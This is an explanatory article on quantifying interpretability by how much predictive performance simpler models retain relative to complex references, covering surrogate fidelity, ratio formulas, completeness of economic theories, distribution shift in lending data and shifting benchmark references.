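# Measuring interpretability by the predictive performance that simpler models retain, with and without distribution shift

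## What is compared, and for what purpose

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its predictions. It can't be measured directly. One indirect method is to take two models of the same problem, one simple enough to read and one too complex, and calculate how much predictive performance is retained when the simple model replaces the complex one or serves as a description of it. Anyone who has the models and the data can recompute the result. However, researchers compute several different ratios of this kind for different purposes, and the resulting numbers look alike.

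### Models and scores

A predictor is a rule that takes inputs, such as the details on a loan application, and returns a guess about an outcome, such as whether the applicant will repay. A loss is the penalty for a wrong guess. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Test error is the average loss on cases that were not used to build the predictor, since a predictor can memorise the cases that were. A model class is a family of predictors with the same form, such as all decision trees (branching sequences of yes-or-no questions) up to a given depth. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the predictor gets right. AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly drawn defaulter as riskier than a randomly drawn repayer. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

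The simple model comes from a class declared readable in advance: short decision trees, linear formulas with few inputs, or additive models, which sum one curve per input. The reference model is the complex model whose performance sets the standard, typically a neural network or a combination of hundreds of trees. The baseline ignores the inputs and always predicts the most common answer.

The baseline's accuracy can be misleadingly high. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) examined American mortgage records in which only 0.58% of the loans from 2010 defaulted. A predictor that always answered "will repay" would have had an accuracy of 99.42% on those loans, but an AUC of 0.5. When the outcome is a quantity, the usual baseline is the average outcome. The common score R² uses this baseline and equals 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to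 the squared error of always predicting the average.

### One loan data set, three questions

In *TIP*, Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018) used anonymised applications for home equity credit, a loan secured on the applicant's house. The task is to predict whether the borrower's payments will fall more than 90 days behind, or worse, within two years. Their complex model was XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. They also trained a single decision tree twice, first on the plain data and then with more weight on past applications for which XGBoost had been confident of the true outcome. The scores below are for the 30% of applications held back for testing.

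| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 73.4% | 0.801 |
| Decision tree, plain training | 71.1% | 0.768 |
| Decision tree, trained with XGBoost's help | 71.6% | 0.776 |

Suppose a bank wants to replace XGBoost with a plain decision tree that its loan officers can follow. It needs to know how much predictive performance it would lose. Retained performance measures this by dividing the tree's score by XGBoost's. For accuracy, the result is 71.1 / 73.4, or about 0.97, and for AUC it is 0.96. The tree misclassifies 23 more applications per thousand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that banks and courts should make this switch as a rule, because the difference in performance is often insignificant on tabular data with meaningful inputs. A bank can use retained performance to check that claim on its own data.

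A bank might instead ask whether XGBoost can be used to improve the tree. The ratio is then the tree's error after the help, 28.4%, divided by its error before, 28.9%, which gives 0.98. XGBoost's own score is not part of the ratio. Dhurandhar and colleagues call this δ-interpretability, and it can also be applied to a person, such as a loan officer who judges a batch of applications, studies an explanation, and judges again. This 0.98 is easy to confuse with the earlier 0.97, but the earlier value means that the tree predicts nearly as well as XGBoost, while this one means that XGBoost's help barely improved the tree.

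The bank's third possible purpose is to keep XGBoost in service and use a tree, called a surrogate, to describe how it behaves. Fidelity is the share of test applications on which the tree and XGBoost give the same answer, whether or not the applicants repaid. The accuracies in the table above constrain fidelity only loosely. With only two possible answers, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If the plain tree makes every mistake that XGBoost makes and some more, they disagree on 2.3% of applications; if they share no mistakes, they disagree on 55.5%. So the fidelity of a tree with 71.1% accuracy could lie anywhere between 44.5% and 97.7%.

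### Accuracy and fidelity

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) draws the standard distinction between accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the extent to which a model correctly predicts unseen cases. Fidelity is the extent to which it imitates a black box, which is a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow. Researchers compute fidelity with the same formulas as accuracy, but use the black box's output in place of the true outcome.

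The two aims conflict wherever the black box is wrong. If XGBoost marks an applicant as a bad risk and the applicant repays, the tree can match either XGBoost or the true outcome, and improving one score lowers the other. *Am I Building a White Box Agent* (2020) calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and recommends optimising accuracy if the readable model is to replace the black box, and fidelity if it is to explain a black box that stays in use. Higher accuracy is even a defect in an explanation, because a tree that predicts better than XGBoost hides where XGBoost fails. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) makes the same distinction for methods that turn a large collection of trees into a short set of rules.

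A simpler model with high fidelity can therefore still be less accurate than the model it imitates. A tree that agreed with XGBoost on 90% of the loan applications could have an accuracy anywhere from 63.4% to 83.4%, depending on which applications they disagreed on. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports actual cases in which linear stand-ins tracked a neural network's output closely but predicted worse than the network, and in some cases worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

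Rudin also objects that a stand-in may reach the black box's answers in a different way. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a stand-in that used race could match most of the model's predictions while giving a false account of how it makes them. Measuring fidelity as the share of matching answers would not reveal this error.

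Fidelity figures from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers use different measures. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists 34 works that measure how closely a surrogate model matches a black box. Their measures include accuracy, squared error, correlation and several others.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from a black box's explanations and tests it. The black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes, so replacing the black box with the additive model would lower AUC by 0.017. A user who keeps the black box and relies on its explanations faces a different loss, which the paper measures as the gap between the black box and the predictor built from its explanations. That gap was small on the data sets tested. The paper acknowledges that an unfaithful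 explanation could yield a predictor that scores well for the wrong reasons.

### Why performance, and who decides what is readable

Researchers use performance because readability has no agreed unit. They can calculate a model's test error from its predictions and the true outcomes, without asking anyone's opinion. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that there is no straightforward way to grade an explanation, because no one knows what the true explanation looks like. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) treats interpretability as relative to a "judge", the particular person who tries to understand the model. An actuary and a first-time borrower could reasonably disagree about how interpretable the same scorecard is. Rudin, who also holds that there can be no single definition, criticises a well-known chart from the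 American defence research agency DARPA in which accuracy falls as interpretability rises. The chart was not based on data, and neither axis has a unit.

Counting a model's parts works as a measure of interpretability within one family of models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, count the non-zero coefficients of linear models and the nodes of trees. But a number of coefficients cannot be compared with a number of nodes, so they did not compare interpretability across families. Their comparison of sixteen methods on 216 data sets covers mainly predictive performance, along with training time.

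Before making such a comparison, researchers must decide which models count as readable. Billa and colleagues limited decision trees to a depth of 6, on the grounds that deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. They also included the k-nearest-neighbours method, which predicts from the most similar past cases. Other researchers might well have excluded it because, although its procedure is easy to state, it offers no formula or tree to look at.

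Regulated lending uses yet another criterion for which models are acceptable. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) describes a regime in which a risk score must never fall when an exposure, such as the share of a credit limit in use, goes up. A model that breaks this rule is inadmissible whatever its accuracy. A large collection of boosted trees can satisfy the rule, even though nobody could read it the way they can read a six-level tree. Tan also found that a component that learned its own summaries of a borrower's history added nothing when the final model could draw on a large unrestricted set of inputs, and added most when the rules admitted only summaries that an auditor could check.

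A performance ratio depends on the class of simpler models chosen before measurement. The method assumes, without testing, that models in this class are readable. If the bank raises its depth limit from 6 to 10, the best available tree can only perform better or the same, so the ratio can only rise or stay the same, even though the deeper trees are harder to read.

### When the data change

Test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases, but a bank applies its model to next year's applicants, who may differ from past ones. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The joint distribution of the inputs X and the outcome Y is P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), where P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs and P(Y | X) is how likely each outcome is given the input. Either factor can change.

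Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then used on cartoons. The pictures look quite different, but the correct way to label them has not changed. For lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of rising wages, which gradually make a model that relies on income outdated. This may not be covariate shift alone, because if prices rise along with wages, a given income buys less than before, and the risk that goes with it may change too.

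Concept shift is a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs, such as a change in the risk at a given income. The same paper's example is a sudden change in the economy or in lending policy.

The loss of accuracy alone is not enough to identify the kind of shift. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used American census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. An XGBoost model trained on Californians lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, and they trace 89% of that loss to a changed relation between inputs and income. They then created an artificial shift within California by training on a sample in which 80% of the people were 25 or younger and testing on one in which 80% were older than 25. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, 11.2 points, but none of that loss came from a changed relation between inputs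 and income.

Both kinds can also occur together and have opposite effects. Lesnik and Schäfer, both of the company Stratyfy, compared mortgages from 2006 and 2010, before and after the financial crisis. Among borrowers with credit scores below 706, the default rate fell from 6.36% to 2.77%. Banks had tightened their standards, and the low-scoring borrowers who still got loans in 2010 had better finances in other respects. A model trained on the 2006 loans predicted that 2.4% of these new borrowers would default. The change in who borrowed thus accounts for a fall from 6.36% to 2.4%, and Lesnik and Schäfer attribute the rise from there to the actual 2.77% to a worse economy. This split depends on the model having been right about 2006, and even a small error in its predictions could explain the 0.37-point rise.

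In tables of records, a changed relation between inputs and outcome seems to be the more common problem. Liu and colleagues studied 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points from one to the other, and the changed relation accounted for most of the loss in at least 80% of them. They suspect missing inputs, because places differ in local conditions that affect income but that the data don't record. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023, revised 2025), a larger version of the study, reports the same finding on eight data sets. But most of the original comparisons were between places, and lenders more often face changes over time. In the one example across time that the original study describes, public health insurance coverage in 2010 and 2017, the changed relation explained only 13% of the loss.

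A shift cannot always be divided into covariate shift and concept shift. If a bank's old records contain no self-employed applicants, the bank cannot compare how those applicants' inputs relate to repayment now with how they did before. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined in such cases, and Liu and colleagues make the comparison only for kinds of people found in both populations.

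## Choosing the formula for retained performance

Even if next year's applicants resemble last year's, a bank that considers replacing XGBoost with a decision tree can calculate the loss in predictive performance in several ways. On the home-loan data, the tree's accuracy is 3% lower than XGBoost's. The tree also makes 9% more mistakes, and it loses 11% of the accuracy that XGBoost gains over always giving the most common answer. These figures differ because each formula divides the same difference in accuracy by a different quantity.

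### The formulas

Let S, C and B be the test-data scores of the simple model, the complex reference model and the baseline, where higher is better. The lower-case letters s, c and b are the corresponding errors. If the score is accuracy, then s = 1 − S, c = 1 − C and b = 1 − B. The irreducible error, m, is the smallest error any predictor could have with the same inputs.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 | Same value for accuracy and error? |
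|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained performance | S / C | Simple model scores zero | Equal scores | No |
| Relative gap | (C − S) / the larger of C and S | Equal scores | Simple model scores zero | No |
| Error ratio | s / c | Simple model makes no errors | Equal errors | No |
| Retention above the baseline | (S − B) / (C − B) | No better than the baseline | Equal scores | Yes |
| Completeness | (b − s) / (b − m) | No better than the baseline | As good as the inputs allow | Yes |

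Retained performance is the easiest of these to explain, but it equals zero only when the simpler model scores zero, which hardly any predictor does. With two possible answers, a coin toss is right about half the time, so even a useless model retains at least half the accuracy of a perfect one. The formula also needs scores that are always positive. R² is negative for any model that predicts worse than the average outcome does, and dividing one negative R² by another would give a positive number that could be mistaken for a good result.

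*The non-linear nature of the cost of comprehensibility* uses the relative gap to compare the best complex model with the best readable one on many data sets. When the complex model scores higher, the gap is 1 minus the retained performance. When the readable model scores higher, its score becomes the divisor and the gap is negative. Suppose the readable model scores 0.8 and the complex model 1.0 on one data set, and the scores are swapped on another. The gaps, 0.2 and −0.2, average to zero, but the retained performances, 0.8 and 1.25, average to 1.025, as if the readable models were slightly better overall.

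The error ratio divides the simpler model's average error by the reference model's. It has no upper limit, and it is undefined if the reference model makes no mistakes. When some mistakes are worse than others, researchers can use the same formula with average costs instead of average errors. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate kidneys from deceased donors, tested a system that settled 93.5% of cases with readable rules. Its average decision cost was 9.1% higher than XGBoost's, a cost ratio of 1.091.

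Retention above the baseline subtracts the baseline's score from the other two scores before dividing. It has the same value for accuracy and error because the constant 1 cancels in each difference, so S − B equals b − s and C − B equals b − c. It falls below 0 if the simple model does worse than the baseline, and it exceeds 1 if the simple model beats the reference.

### The home-loan models under each formula

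Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested a naive Bayes classifier on the home-loan applications, a simple model that treats each input as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the resulting probabilities. Its accuracy was 66.9% and its AUC was 0.759, compared with 71.1% and 0.768 for the plainly trained tree and 73.4% and 0.801 for XGBoost.

The first four formulas can be calculated from these scores and a baseline. If the baseline is a coin toss, with an accuracy of 50%, the tree retains (71.1 − 50) / (73.4 − 50), or 0.90. Always giving the more common answer is slightly more accurate than a coin toss. OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023), a public copy of the data, leaves out people with no credit history, as Dhurandhar and colleagues did. Of its 9,871 applications, 5,136 (52.03%) have the more common outcome. With that baseline, the tree retains 19.07 / 21.37, or 0.89. The balance may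 differ a little among the 30% of applications held back for testing, but a shift of one percentage point would change the result by less than 0.01.

| Measure | Tree, accuracy | Tree, AUC | Naive Bayes, accuracy | Naive Bayes, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained performance | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.948 |
| Relative gap | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.089 | 0.052 |
| Error ratio | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
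| Retention above the baseline | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

For AUC, the baseline is 0.5 and the error is 1 minus the AUC.

The baseline hardly matters here because the two outcomes are almost equally common. It would matter much more for the 2010 mortgages, where a model that always predicted repayment would retain at least 99.4% of any reference model's accuracy, but its retention above the baseline would be 0.

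Naive Bayes retains 0.70 above the baseline on accuracy, but 0.86 on AUC. AUC depends only on how a model ranks applicants, while accuracy also depends on the cut-off between good and bad risks. Naive Bayes often produces probabilities that are too extreme, so a poor cut-off may explain much of the difference. If so, a bank that sets its own cut-off would lose less by using naive Bayes than the accuracy figures indicate.

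Rescaling a score can also change the apparent loss. Lenders often report the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1 and contains the same information as AUC. The tree retains 96% of XGBoost's AUC but only 89% of its Gini coefficient. Retention above the baseline is 89% for both, because the baseline AUC of 0.5 corresponds to a Gini coefficient of 0.

The choice of formula can change which simple model appears closer to its reference. The additive model in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* has an AUC of 0.900 against the black box's 0.917, so it retains 0.98 of the AUC, more than the home-loan tree's 0.96. But its error ratio is 0.100 / 0.083, or 1.20, worse than the tree's 1.17. A given difference in scores adds more to the error ratio when the reference model is closer to a perfect score.

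### Completeness

The tree's score of 0.89 means that it captures most of the predictive patterns XGBoost captures, but XGBoost may itself miss some. *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing a model with the best predictor that the inputs allow. The simple models in the paper are theories of human behaviour with a few adjustable parameters, and the paper presents this measure, called completeness, partly as a way to calculate how much predictive power researchers give up by insisting on an interpretable model.

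A predictor's expected error is its average loss over the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. For each combination of inputs, the ideal predictor makes the guess with the lowest expected loss. If the loss is the squared error, this guess is the average outcome among all cases with those inputs. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, it is the most common outcome among them. The ideal predictor's expected error is the irreducible error m, which is usually above zero. For example, if 70% of applicants with identical records repay, the best guess for all of them is "will repay", which is wrong for 30%.

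No predictor can remove m, so the most that any model can take off the baseline's error is b − m. The simple model takes off b − s. Completeness is the second quantity divided by the first:

completeness = (b − s) / (b − m)

*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) rewrites this as 1 − (s − m) / (b − m), or 1 minus the share of avoidable error that remains. With squared error, s − m is the average squared distance between the simple model's predictions and the ideal predictor's, so the randomness of individual outcomes cancels out. With squared error and a baseline that always predicts the average outcome, completeness equals the simple model's R² divided by the ideal predictor's R². It is then a form of retained performance with the ideal predictor as the reference model.

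A real reference model can't have a lower expected error than the ideal predictor, so dividing by b − c instead of b − m gives a result at least as high as completeness. The tree's 0.89 is therefore an upper limit on its completeness, apart from sampling error. The true value could be well below 0.89 if XGBoost's error is well above the ideal predictor's.

Fudenberg and colleagues use an example to show why the ideal predictor matters. The outcome depends on two inputs, x₁ and x₂. All three are either 0 or 1, and the four combinations of inputs are equally common. The table gives the average outcome for each combination under two processes.

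| x₁ | x₂ | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model predicts 0.5 × (x₁ + x₂). It is exactly right when both inputs are 0 or both are 1. In the two cases where the inputs differ, it predicts 0.5 while the outcome is either 0 or 1, so the squared error is 0.25. The mean squared error over the four input combinations is therefore 0.125 under both processes.

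Under process A, no predictor can do better. Under process B, a predictor can predict 0.1 in one mixed case and 0.9 in the other, which lowers the squared error in those cases to 0.09 and the overall average to 0.045. The baseline that always predicts the average outcome, 0.5, has an error of 0.25 under both processes. The model's completeness is therefore 0.125 / 0.125 = 1 under process A, but 0.125 / 0.205 = 0.61 under process B. The better predictor for process B is just as easy to read, with a weight of 0.9 on x₁ and 0.1 on x₂.

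### Completeness in experiments

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to three kinds of behaviour. They used experiments in which many people answered the same questions, so that they could estimate the ideal predictor with a lookup table of the average or most common answer to each question.

In the first experiment, 179 students in Zurich considered 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes, and named the lowest certain payment they would prefer to each one. The model was Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses differently and misjudge probabilities. The version tested has four parameters, two for the value of money and two for the distortion of probabilities. The baseline predicted that people would name the lottery's average payout.

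The mean squared error was 103.81 for the baseline, 68.43 for the theory and 65.58 for the lookup table. Even the lookup table had a large error because different students gave different answers about the same lottery. The theory removed 35.38 of the 38.23 that could be avoided, for a reported completeness of 92%. No other formula based only on the payouts and probabilities could do much better on these data. Fudenberg and colleagues also tried 1,000 alternative baselines from each of three families of simpler theories, and completeness never fell below 89%.

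A near-complete model can still improve with more information. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to a few of the lotteries and fitted the theory to each group separately, which lowered its error to 57.14. The lookup table's error also fell, to 55.45, and the theory was 96% complete. These errors come from a different split of students and lotteries, so they are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones.

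The second experiment used games in which each player chooses one of three actions. Its model assumes that people differ in how many steps ahead they reason about their opponents, and its baseline guesses at random. The error is the share of choices predicted wrongly.

| Games | Model's error | Irreducible error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action is always worse than another | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
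| Cooperation would pay both players much more | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| One action is clearly best against a random opponent | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |

The model's error is lower in the second set of games than in the first, but its completeness is the same because people's choices in the second set are also easier to predict. So the lower error doesn't mean the model explains those choices any better.

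In the third experiment, people wrote strings of eight imaginary coin flips and tried to make them look random. The task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. The baseline, which always gives heads a probability of 0.5, has a squared error of exactly 0.25. A model by the economists Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos assumes that people expect heads to follow tails, and tails to follow heads, more often than they would by chance. It lowered the error to 0.2492, an improvement of only 0.0008, or 0.3% of the baseline's error. But the lookup table reached only 0.2441, so the model achieved 0.0008 / 0.0059, or 14%, of the possible improvement. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), which introduced the idea of completeness with the same task, had estimated that existing theories achieved roughly 15%.

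The 14% is evidence that a better model is possible, whereas someone who saw only the 0.3% might conclude that people's coin flips are too random to predict and that the model is as good as any. In this case, a better readable model does exist. Fudenberg and colleagues found that an eight-row table based only on the number of heads in the first seven flips achieved 59% of the possible improvement.

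The 14% is a rough figure. Across the ten portions of the data used for testing, the model's error had a standard deviation of 0.0007, almost as large as the improvement. The result also depended on which strings were included. Using only the first 25 strings from each participant left the model's error almost unchanged at 0.2491, but its completeness fell to 5% because the lookup table's error dropped to 0.2326. Removing the 100 participants whose strings looked least random instead gave a completeness of 12%.

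An appendix repeats the test with the share of wrong guesses as the error. The Rabin–Vayanos model then scores 9%, behind an older model by Rabin that scores 19%, up from 10% with squared error. Changing the loss function can reorder models in this way, but these 9% and 19% scores are unreliable because the appendix gives an irreducible error of 0.23. The main analysis puts the lowest possible squared error at 0.2441, which is so close to 0.25 that even an ideal predictor must guess wrong more than 40% of the time.

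Later studies have found both high and low completeness. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reviews studies that mostly approximate the ideal predictor with a flexible machine-learning algorithm. Economic models came close to the algorithms in predicting how people value simple lotteries and how often they cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They fell far short for lotteries with unknown probabilities and for several kinds of games. Liang considers it an open question what separates the two groups of problems.

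One case in the review shows how researchers can use a low value. Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita found that a standard model of learning was only about 30% complete for a game that people played repeatedly. They examined which inputs the machine-learning algorithm relied on and discovered that players sorted their possible actions into two classes and avoided repeating themselves within a class. When they added this habit to a learning model, it predicted as well as the best algorithm. If the original model had been nearly complete, they would have needed new kinds of information to improve on it.

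A model can also score high on completeness because it is flexible enough to fit any pattern, so economists pair completeness with restrictiveness, a measure of how much a model rules out. In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) objects that the two measures cannot rank two models when the more complete one is also less restrictive. Cueva instead replaces prediction error with description length, the amount of information needed to record the data using the model, plus a penalty for flexibility. The resulting ratio is the share of the possible compression that the model achieves.

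Cueva tested the approach on simulated choices between lotteries, using two theories with two parameters each. When the less flexible theory had generated the data, choosing the theory with the lower error on held-out data identified it in 68% of simulations, and choosing by description length identified it in 99%. Another way to limit the advantage of flexible models is to avoid fitting them to training data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead draws a theory's parameters at random and averages the prediction errors over the draws before calculating completeness.

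### Which formula to use

All five formulas rank simple models in the same order if the data, score and reference model are the same. The choice of formula matters for deciding whether a loss is acceptable and for comparing losses across data sets.

The error ratio is usually the most informative measure for deciding on a single replacement, because the consequences come from the mistakes. If the bank knows what a missed default costs and what it loses by refusing a good applicant, it should use the ratio of average costs instead. Either ratio needs the absolute numbers next to it. For the home-loan tree, an error ratio of 1.09 means 23 extra mistakes per thousand applications, but if the reference model were wrong only once in a thousand cases, the same ratio would mean about one extra mistake in ten thousand.

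Retention above the baseline is a better choice for comparing data sets with very different baselines, such as one where the most common answer is right 52% of the time and another where it is right 99% of the time. It becomes unstable when the reference model barely beats the baseline, because a tiny change in either score can then change the ratio a lot. Researchers should report such data sets separately or give the plain difference in scores. The relative gap avoids this instability and treats wins by either model equally, so it is convenient for averaging over many data sets. However, it makes losses look small when the baseline is already accurate.

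Completeness suits a researcher who wants to know whether to look for a better readable model or better inputs. It is less useful to a bank, which can't deploy the ideal predictor and needs to know what it would lose by giving up its current model. Retained performance in its plain form is mainly useful for showing a general audience how close two scores are, as long as the audience is also told what a model with no information would score.

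Whichever formula they choose, researchers should report the raw scores of the simple model, the reference model and the baseline, and say which scoring metric they used. Readers can then calculate the first four measures. To calculate completeness, readers also need the estimate of the irreducible error, the method used to estimate it and the list of inputs. The inputs matter because adding one can lower the irreducible error, so that a model previously counted as complete no longer is.

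A single ratio can also hide large differences between groups of cases. In the kidney study, most of the 9.1% increase from using the readable rules came from the less certain cases, and essentially none came from the more certain ones. A hospital that saw this breakdown could use the rules for the more certain cases and look more closely at the rest.

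## Choosing the reference model and estimating the ratio

All of these formulas use scores that depend on how a researcher sets up the comparison. With any of them, a careless set-up can make a simple model look almost as good as a complex one, or much worse. The safest procedure is to fix the inputs, the class of simple models and the reference in advance, tune both models with equal effort, test them on data not used to train or tune either, and calculate an interval for the result.

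### Inputs and size limit

Both models need the same inputs. If XGBoost receives an applicant's full payment history and the tree receives only a summary, the ratio combines the performance lost because the tree is simpler with the performance lost because it has less data. To separate the two, the researcher can give the tree the full history and check whether the gap closes.

Completeness depends heavily on which inputs the reference model uses, as the coin-flip data of Fudenberg and colleagues show. A lookup table that predicts the eighth flip from flips 4 to 7 is the best possible predictor with those inputs, so it is 100% complete relative to them. The same table is only 36% complete relative to one that uses all seven earlier flips. The drop comes from ignoring the first three flips and has nothing to do with readability.

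The researcher should also choose the class of simple models and its size limit before seeing any test scores. Someone who tries every tree depth from 2 to 10 and reports the one with the best test score has used the test data to choose the limit. If no limit is obviously right, a curve of performance against model size is more useful than a single ratio. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework* (Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) plots test error against the number of leaves, the end points where a tree gives its prediction. Readers can then pick the largest tree they consider readable and see how much predictive performance is lost at that size.

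### Weak references

A weak reference model inflates the share of performance that the simple model appears to retain. The clearest warning sign is a simple model that matches or beats its reference, as happened in one of the experiments by Afrabandpey and colleagues.

In one study, researchers first trained a complex model, the reference, and then fitted a decision tree to its predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. They compared three references: a collection of trees with a well-chosen number of trees, a similar collection with only three trees, and a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth surface through the data. The tasks were to predict body fat, baseball salaries and the insurance risk of cars. On average over 50 runs, more accurate references produced more accurate decision trees. But on one data set, decision trees of some sizes predicted better than the Gaussian process they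 were fitted to.

Afrabandpey and colleagues suggest that the tree made more cautious predictions for test cases outside the range of the training data. They also say they did not try to find the best settings for the Gaussian process. The tree's better result is therefore weak evidence that using a simpler model does not reduce predictive performance on that data set. When a simple model outperforms the reference, a researcher should try a second reference model of a different kind.

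A tree can also benefit from imitating a good reference. In an artificial example from the same paper, the data came from a smooth curve with added random noise. A tree of depth 4 fitted directly to the data followed the noise, while a tree of the same depth fitted to a Gaussian process's predictions stayed closer to the true curve. When the simple model learns from the reference's predictions, replacing the reference changes the simple model too, so the ratio may move in either direction. If the simple model learns only from the data, a better reference can only lower the ratio.

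### How references have improved since 2025

A reference that is strong when a study appears may be weak a year later. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, introduced a "living" benchmark, to which researchers keep adding models. It contains 51 data sets selected from 1,053 candidates, including a version of the home-loan applications. For each method it reports improvability:

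improvability = (own error − best error) / own error

The best error is the lowest error any method achieved on the data set, and the benchmark averages improvability over all data sets. Subtracting improvability from 1 gives the best error divided by the method's own error, which is the reciprocal of the error ratio.

The strongest newcomers are tabular foundation models. Developers train such a model once on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it then predicts the unlabelled ones without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standings for October 2026, when the benchmark had 99 entries, up from 44 in June 2025. The table shows four older methods, each after tuning.

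| Method | Improvability, June 2025 | Improvability, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 6.4% | 15.1% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 8.3% | 17.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 9.1% | 17.8% |

The best error fell from about 92% of LightGBM's error to about 83%, and by nearly the same proportion, roughly a tenth, relative to the other three. It would also have fallen relative to the error of a simple model that stayed the same. In June 2025, the benchmark's additive model, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), had an improvability of 14.4%, which means the best error was 85.6% of the EBM's error. If that share also fell by a tenth, it would now be about 77%, even though the EBM predicts exactly as well as before.

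Some of this change may not be real progress. With 99 entries instead of 44, the luckiest entry on each data set will look better, and the maintainers may have re-run some of the older methods. The average also mixes different kinds of error for different tasks, so *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record performance, analyses the benchmark's three task types separately. Still, luck is unlikely to explain all of the change, because the foundation model LimiX-2 has an improvability of 3.3% among the 99 entries, while the best value among the original 44 was RealMLP's 6.4%.

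The top-ranked model also changes quickly. *TabFM* (2026) reported in September that the TabFM model ranked first among untuned foundation models, with an Elo rating, which summarises wins and losses between pairs of methods, of 1,785. In the October standings it had dropped to sixth, although its rating was almost the same at 1,781. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported in May that its model family gave the best performance for its computing time by a large margin, but by October the standard TabPFN-3 was twelfth.

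Erickson and colleagues used AutoGluon, which automatically combines many models, to represent what a practitioner could easily achieve. TabFM beat a later version of AutoGluon in 72% of head-to-head comparisons. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its strongest variant won 79% and 82% of comparisons against two configurations of a still newer version. These are the developers' own figures, but they suggest that a ratio calculated against the best practical system of 2025 would now be too favourable to the simple model.

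A published ratio should therefore name the reference, its version and the date. An old ratio is still a correct comparison with that particular model. A bank that runs XGBoost and doesn't plan to adopt a foundation model can keep XGBoost as its reference, but a researcher who wants to know how much predictive performance is lost in general by requiring a readable model can't.

### Estimating the irreducible error

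The researcher can avoid this dependence on the current best model if the data contain many cases for each distinct input, because the error of a lookup table on new cases then approximates the irreducible error. Fudenberg and colleagues had an average of 179 answers per lottery, 50 per game and 164 per sequence of coin flips.

The table needs this many repeats because an average of a few answers is unreliable. If the irreducible squared error is m and each average comes from n answers, the table's expected squared error is about m × (1 + 1/n). Fudenberg and colleagues checked whether they had enough data by repeating the estimate on random subsets of their data.

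| Share of data used | Table's error, lotteries | Table's error, coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.47 | 0.2592 |
| 50% | 65.68 | 0.2458 |
| 70% | 65.68 | 0.2448 |
| 100% | 65.58 | 0.2441 |

With a tenth of the data, the lottery table had about 16 answers per lottery. The formula predicts an excess error of about 6%, which matches the experiment. The table's error was 69.47, higher than prospect theory's error of 68.43 on the full data. Using 69.47 as the irreducible error would make the theory 103% complete, which is impossible and shows that the table had too little data. For the coin flips, the small table's error was higher than even the baseline's 0.25.

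On the full data, the lottery estimate has levelled off. The coin-flip estimate is still falling slightly, so the 14% completeness of the Rabin–Vayanos model may be a little too high.

A lookup table doesn't work for the home-loan data because, with more than 20 inputs, hardly any two applicants are identical and most rows would contain a single case. A machine-learning model must therefore replace the ideal predictor, so the resulting completeness, such as the tree's 0.89, is only an upper bound.

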